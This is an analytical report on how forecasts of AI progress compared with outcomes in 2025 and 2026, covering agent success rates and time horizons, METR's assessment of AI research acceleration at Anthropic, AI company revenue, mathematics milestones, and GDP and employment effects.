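Errors in the estimated human times shorten the 80% horizon in particular. Agents will often fail at the tasks labelled as 15 minutes that really take hours, and often succeed at the ones labelled as eight hours that really take one. This flattens the curve of success rate against task length, so success looks too low on short tasks and too high on long ones.

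The field success rate is a better guide than the test horizon to how much work to give an agent at OpenAI today, while the test horizon better indicates what the agent could do with complete instructions and a clear goal.

### A low level and a rising trend

A system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, whose success rate falls with task length at a typical rate, should succeed at roughly 87% to 94% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46%. Researchers may have used weaker models for some of the work, but a forecaster who took METR's chart as a description of daily use would have greatly overestimated the agents' success rate.

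The trend is much closer to what the tests show. Applying the same calculation to OpenAI's March figures gives these changes over seven months.

| Field horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% field horizon grew somewhat more slowly than METR's test horizons, which doubled about every 3.6 months. The 80% field horizon barely grew. This agrees with Naam's finding that, at 80% success, OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolated benchmarks or *AI 2027* would predict. On these figures, agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, as one would expect if a fixed share of requests fails regardless of the agent's ability.

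But the 80% horizons in this calculation come from extending a curve far below two hours, so small errors change them greatly. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time about eight months. The same change would have moved the 50% horizon only from 2.2 hours to 2.3. The evidence that agents are improving at long tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that their reliability on short ones has stalled.

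In deployment, the log-odds of success rose by 0.15 a month on the shorter tasks and 0.18 on the longer ones. This was slower than the monthly rise of 0.25 on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index and 0.37 on FrontierMath, though changes in delegation make the comparison rough. If progress in deployment continued at the same pace, agents would complete 80% of the tasks in each group without help by about September 2027.

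The gap can also be expressed as a delay of about fourteen months. OpenAI's field horizon in October 2026 was 2.2 hours, about the same as GPT-5's horizon in METR's tests in August 2025. Someone who said in 2025 that a two-hour test horizon did not mean agents could do two hours of research unaided was right at the time, but agents were becoming able to do such research little more than a year later.

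### Lines of code and hours of work

Companies often announce numbers larger than these success rates. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Tom's Hardware had earlier reported a figure of over 80% for merged code, which is code that engineers have accepted into the company's software.

The share of code written by AI can rise even if the AI isn't doing harder work. Suppose an engineer who writes 100 lines a day starts using an agent that adds 900 lines of tests and one-off scripts. AI now writes 90% of the code, but useful output may have risen only slightly if the engineer would never have bothered with most of those scripts. AI would also write almost all the code if an engineer planned a program in detail and had an agent type it, even though the engineer had done most of the thinking.

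Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It acknowledges that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and says the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Still, most of the code the company accepts comes from AI, which shows that the models can write usable code for real programming work. It doesn't show how long or difficult a task they can handle.

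Agent hours are even weaker evidence. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this figure measures running time, not discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that repeats the same mistake all night adds a full workday to the total, and a better model that finishes a four-hour task in one hour would reduce it.

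By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI. The median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose from over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributes part of the recent increase to more expensive models and to changes in how the agents behave. OpenAI also cautions that the number of experiments per researcher, which reached a record in August, rose while the company's computing power was growing.

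OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this answer means that a team of six with agents is worth at least as much as a team of ten without them, a gain of about 67% per person. The trade was hypothetical, though, and people have overestimated such gains before. METR (2026) similarly criticized a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample, the wording of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

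### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI does a growing share of AI research, models should improve faster. METR tested this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic.

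METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3.

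Some of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a single jump in ability with the release of Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the same rate, could explain the results if only the public models are considered. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models' scores rule out that explanation.

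Anthropic's index is built from benchmark scores, so it can't show whether benchmarks overstate ability. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, where any overstatement is smallest.

METR may have had better evidence than it published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

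METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this judgment too. She took no part in her colleagues' assessment and did not see the full version.

Cotra calculates that AI must be speeding up the researchers far more than it speeds up overall progress. Progress comes partly from computing power, which grows at a rate c, and partly from better software, which grows at a rate s. If AI doubles the total by improving software alone, it must multiply software progress by a factor k such that

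$$c + ks = 2(c + s), \qquad k = 2 + \frac{c}{s}$$

If software contributes half to two-thirds of progress, k is 2.5 to 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and its causes. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. Her simple model weights labour and experiments equally, so doubling the rate of discovery through labour alone takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. She raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

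Anthropic's record of Claude's work makes a tenfold speedup look high. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If that 26% took no human time, researchers would finish all the work about 1.35 times as fast. To reach ten times, they would also have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. AI may help a great deal with work it does not lead, and the share it leads probably grew by October. But if the tenfold figure is too high, either AI has contributed less to the acceleration than METR guesses, or Cotra's model overestimates how much labour the acceleration requires.

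Forecasters seem to have underestimated this acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Both had followed the subject closely. They misjudged the pace of research inside a company, although the published measurement of that pace still depends on benchmarks.

Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, so Anthropic's result may not hold across the whole industry. Anthropic may be ahead, or the two companies may define "significant" differently.

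Companies can have reasons to exaggerate their progress. Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's coding figures self-reported and unaudited, and notes that the company published them days after filing to go public. But a company may also prefer a lower figure. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, and in August the company said in a public document that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

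In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could learn this only because Anthropic had given METR access to the private version of the risk report.

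## How forecasts of real-world effects turned out

If forecasters were right about capability and wrong only about the tests, their forecasts of revenue, use at work and economic growth should have held up. Checking those forecasts tests this objection more directly than any benchmark can. The oldest set of results supports it.

### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with prize money for the forecasters. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked whether the crowd's errors tended to go in one direction.

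The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, counts of new research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. For each question, Prieto took the crowd's final probability distribution, F, and found how much of it lay below the actual value, x:

$$u = F(x)$$

If u is 0.9, the crowd thought there was a 90% chance of a result lower than the actual one. Values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the crowd is unbiased, and bunch near 1 if it expects too little progress. Prieto reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress.

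Forecasts on the 69 questions showed no overall bias because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and research papers. Its economic forecasts were slightly too high, but chance could easily explain the difference. Prieto notes that this is consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and real-world impact fail to keep up.

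Prieto also doubts that the other indicators are informative about AI. One set of questions used the TOP500 list of supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics chips. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Computing power and papers are also not effects of using AI. Forecasters could overestimate how many papers will be written about AI and still underestimate AI itself.

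The economic forecasts were not especially accurate either. A crowd can be unbiased even if it makes large errors, as long as they fall in both directions. Some of the tournament's biggest surprises were about economic indicators. Across all questions, the crowd did only a little better than someone who spread their probability evenly over the permitted range.

Most of the questions resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after. OpenAI's 2022 revenue was reportedly $28 million (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*), so there was hardly any commercial effect to forecast. Later surveys could include questions about AI that many people were paying for.

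### Revenue, risk and public concern in 2025

The AI Digest survey, whose respondents came close on most benchmark scores for 2025, also covered real-world effects. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Dean and Lifland (2025) recall in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that many people were then debating whether AI progress was stalling.

Survey respondents forecast the combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Even these unusually optimistic respondents underestimated revenue, which Epoch AI calls the survey's most striking result.

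Part of the miss came from an old starting figure. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI number from August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4 times. Applying that growth to the right starting figure gives

$$\frac{16}{4.7} \times 6.4 \approx 21.8$$

or $21.8 billion. The old figure therefore explains about 40% of the error. The rest came from expecting growth of 3.4 times when revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

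Respondents also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that its cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. If the three rises were independent, the forecasts implied a 12% chance that all of them would happen, so the miss is fairly mild.

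One reason for the 30% forecast was that many respondents doubted a model could invent a truly new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. Another was that they doubted a model could give much help to someone with only basic training in biology. Here they underestimated capability, because GPT-5.2 seems to be able to give that help, although the evidence is OpenAI's rating of its own product.

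The respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Some of those with the highest forecasts had expected job losses to alarm people. That percentage depends on how worried people are about other problems, so it is very weak evidence about what AI can do.

### The expert panel's forecasts for work and revenue

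Most members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, according to Todd, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The share had already been about 4.1% in November 2024, so these members were in effect predicting no growth. The median expert expected 18% by the end of 2030. Reaching 18% from 5.7% requires growth of about 26% a year, slower than the growth from late 2024 to late 2025.

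The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd reports that the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's figure needs checking, because news outlets reported a figure for OpenAI in September that turned out to be $20 billion too high.

According to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), outlets mistakenly reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion, a figure meant to follow Anthropic's accounting method. OpenAI's own method gives $50 billion. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales.

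Even after the correction, the forecast was too low. You and Bye put the combined figure at $105 billion in August, including just over $40 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic then reported $81 billion for the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives about $131 billion, nearly 50% more than the superforecasters expected.

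That total still mixes two accounting methods. OpenAI's method reduced its figure from $70 billion to $50 billion. The same proportional reduction would put Anthropic's figure at about $58 billion and the total at $108 billion, still a fifth above the forecast. The total would match the $90 billion forecast only if cloud providers kept about half of Anthropic's reported revenue.

Annualised figures can also mislead by projecting one good month over a year. But Anthropic told investors that its actual revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Four such quarters would total $67 billion, close to the annualised figure of $65 billion for the end of July.

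The table compares several revenue forecasts. The last three are for December 2026, so their outcomes may still change.

| Forecaster | Companies and date | Annualised revenue forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents (median) | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
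| Panel superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | About $131 billion |
| Ajeya Cotra | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2026 | $110 billion | At least $131 billion |
| Todd | Leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | About $131 billion for the two largest |

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred, but its revenue forecast was far too low. Todd's forecast is the exception, because it will probably turn out to be much too high.

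### Why revenue is not capability

Revenue depends on prices and the number of paying customers, as well as on what the product can do. You and Bye separate progress, meaning better models, from diffusion, meaning wider use of existing models. They expect that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow. A forecaster could therefore have judged the models correctly and underestimated only how fast companies would buy them.

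Companies can also pay for tools that do not yet help them much. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and outside experts had also predicted that it would save time. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no significant association between deep use of AI in business processes and revenue per employee. But deep adoption had reached only 5.7% in 2025, so a moderate benefit would be hard to detect. The study also makes no claim about cause and effect.

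The timing of the growth suggests that better models partly caused it. You and Bye's leading explanation for the acceleration in 2026 is that coding agents became good enough for serious use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the next quarter. Customers merely trying a fashionable product would have had less reason to spend more when that model came out.

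OpenAI's recent sales show the opposite pattern. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites sources who blame the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra had just scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its adapted setup. The record score evidently did not lead customers to spend more, as we would expect from the modest objection. Some may have preferred Anthropic, whose annualised revenue grew by about a quarter between July and October.

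OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that its advertising business was growing quickly. If advertising becomes a large part of AI revenue, total revenue will be a weaker measure of capability, because advertisers pay to reach an audience.

Revenue is a noisy measure of capability, but flaws in benchmarks cannot by themselves explain the errors in revenue forecasts, because those forecasts were not judged by benchmark scores. A sceptic would also have to argue that buyers are mistaken about what they are getting, or that they adopted mediocre tools unusually fast.

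### The forecast about unsolved mathematics

Open mathematical problems come closer to testing ability itself, because solving one doesn't depend on prices or customers, and there is no answer key. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one already, about 28 years ahead of that forecast.

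An earlier survey in the same series, from the autumn of 2023, gave a median of 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat, so the researchers thought the goal was no closer after another year of progress. In the 2023 survey, they expected 35 of 39 tasks to have at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Two of the four exceptions were in mathematics. They expected it to take 17 years before a machine could wire a new house, and 22 years before AI could prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. Mathematics was one of the few areas where they were especially pessimistic, so their error there is a poor guide to how badly they misjudged other kinds of work.

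The expert panel did better, with a median forecast of a 60% chance by 2040, but it also forecast later. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025, weeks after AI reached gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad, which was earlier than forecasters had expected. If the 60% were spread evenly over the period, the chance for any one year would be about 4%, so even after that result the experts thought a solution within about a year was very unlikely.

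Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus also expected a solution much sooner than the surveyed researchers did. Their median date in *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it could resolve years after AI finds a solution. This may explain part of any gap between the forecast and what has happened.

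### Growth and jobs

Forecasts of little effect on GDP and employment have held up so far. In March 2025, Todd expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while". HRD America reported that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 that month. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

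National totals can hide effects on particular groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. At the top 15 technology companies, people with up to one year of experience made up 15% of new hires in 2019 and 2023 but about 7% by late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Some panel members blamed AI for this and others blamed the wider economy.

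The forecasts for the whole economy were correct but easy to make, because GDP and employment usually change slowly. Predicting no change would have done well without any assumptions about AI, as it did on many questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

The AI industry is also still small compared with the world economy. You and Bye put the generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year, which they describe as around one-thousandth of the world economy. Even if each dollar spent produced three dollars of extra output, the total would be well under 1% of world output, spread over several years.

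To see how little the absence of a GDP effect tells us, suppose that a weak AI would leave GDP looking normal by now with probability 95%, and a highly capable one would do so with probability 85%. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that AI is weak at

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.85 \times 0.5} \approx 0.53$$

The evidence moves them only from 50% to 53%.

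Economists' forecasts imply that economic growth is a poor way to detect AI capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists forecast what they expected overall and what they would expect if AI progressed rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI in 2030 outperforms all software engineers and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

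The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5%, or 3.5% in the rapid scenario. The working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compares the 2.5% with typical baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. But the economists' 80% interval for growth in 2050 in the rapid scenario runs from 1% to 7%, so by their forecast, ordinary growth would not be surprising even decades after AI had surpassed every programmer.

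The economists expected such a delay because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they came into wide use. Power stations, data centers and robot factories also take years to build, and work that still needs people can limit output even if AI speeds up all the other work.

The economists expected slow effects but still underestimated capability. They gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario for 2030, in which AI can, among other things, complete coding tasks that would take a person five days. By November 2026, AI was completing software tasks of about that length in METR's tests, though with a 50% success rate. The household robots and well-written novels that the scenario also includes had not arrived. At least one ability the economists associated with 2030 was arriving four years early, while GDP looked much as they expected.

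### People who expected high scores and slow effects

The objection most clearly vindicates the forecasters who expected high benchmark scores and slow real-world effects from the start. Epoch AI gives the example of a disagreement between Eli Lifland, whose median date for human-level AI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expected it decades later.

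Lifland and Erdil can make the same forecast for a benchmark because they disagree about what happens after AI reaches the score. Lifland thinks high scores on research programming suggest that AI will soon automate AI research, which would speed up everything else. Someone with Erdil's view can see the same score and think most of the progress is still to come, because a benchmark is a poor stand-in for the work. A new record gives that person little reason to change their mind, so keeping their view isn't an excuse made after the fact.

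The AI Digest results suggest that some forecasters do hold this position. Respondents who expected human-level machines only after 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as the rest. But they also tended to predict lower scores. Many of them therefore doubted the pace of progress as well as the meaning of the tests.

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines had predicted, but more useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines had predicted. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as the main exception. GDP also fits Patel's description, but revenue has grown faster than even most people with short timelines expected. A forecaster who predicted slow growth in both was therefore right only about GDP.

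Erdil and Patel have both changed their views. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Earlier that month, Patel had said he had changed his mind, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

Members of the expert panel have also raised their estimates of AI's eventual effects. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These changes are small, and the outcome is years away, but they suggest that panel members thought the intervening progress mattered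 for the real world as well as for benchmarks.

### Direction of error by type of forecast

| Type of forecast | Direction of error | What the error says about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, Metaculus tournament | Too low | Depends on what each benchmark measures |
| Computing power and paper counts, same tournament | Too high | Almost nothing, since neither is an effect of using AI |
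| Economic indicators, same tournament | Slightly too high, possibly by chance | Very little, since most came due before AI products sold widely |
| AI company revenue, 2025 and 2026 | Mostly much too low | Models were probably more useful than expected, but faster adoption could explain part of the error |
| Share of work that AI assists, 2025 | Too low | More people found a use for AI, though perhaps a minor one |
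| OpenAI's biological and related risk rating, 2025 | Too low | Models gave non-experts more help than expected, in OpenAI's judgment |
| Public concern about technology, 2025 | Too high | Almost nothing |
| Speedup of experienced developers, early 2025 | Much too high | AI was less helpful to experts on familiar code than expected |
| Solving a major open mathematical problem | Decades too late | Forecasters greatly underestimated ability in mathematics |
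| GDP and total employment | About right so far | Very little, since weak and strong AI could both leave them unchanged at this stage |
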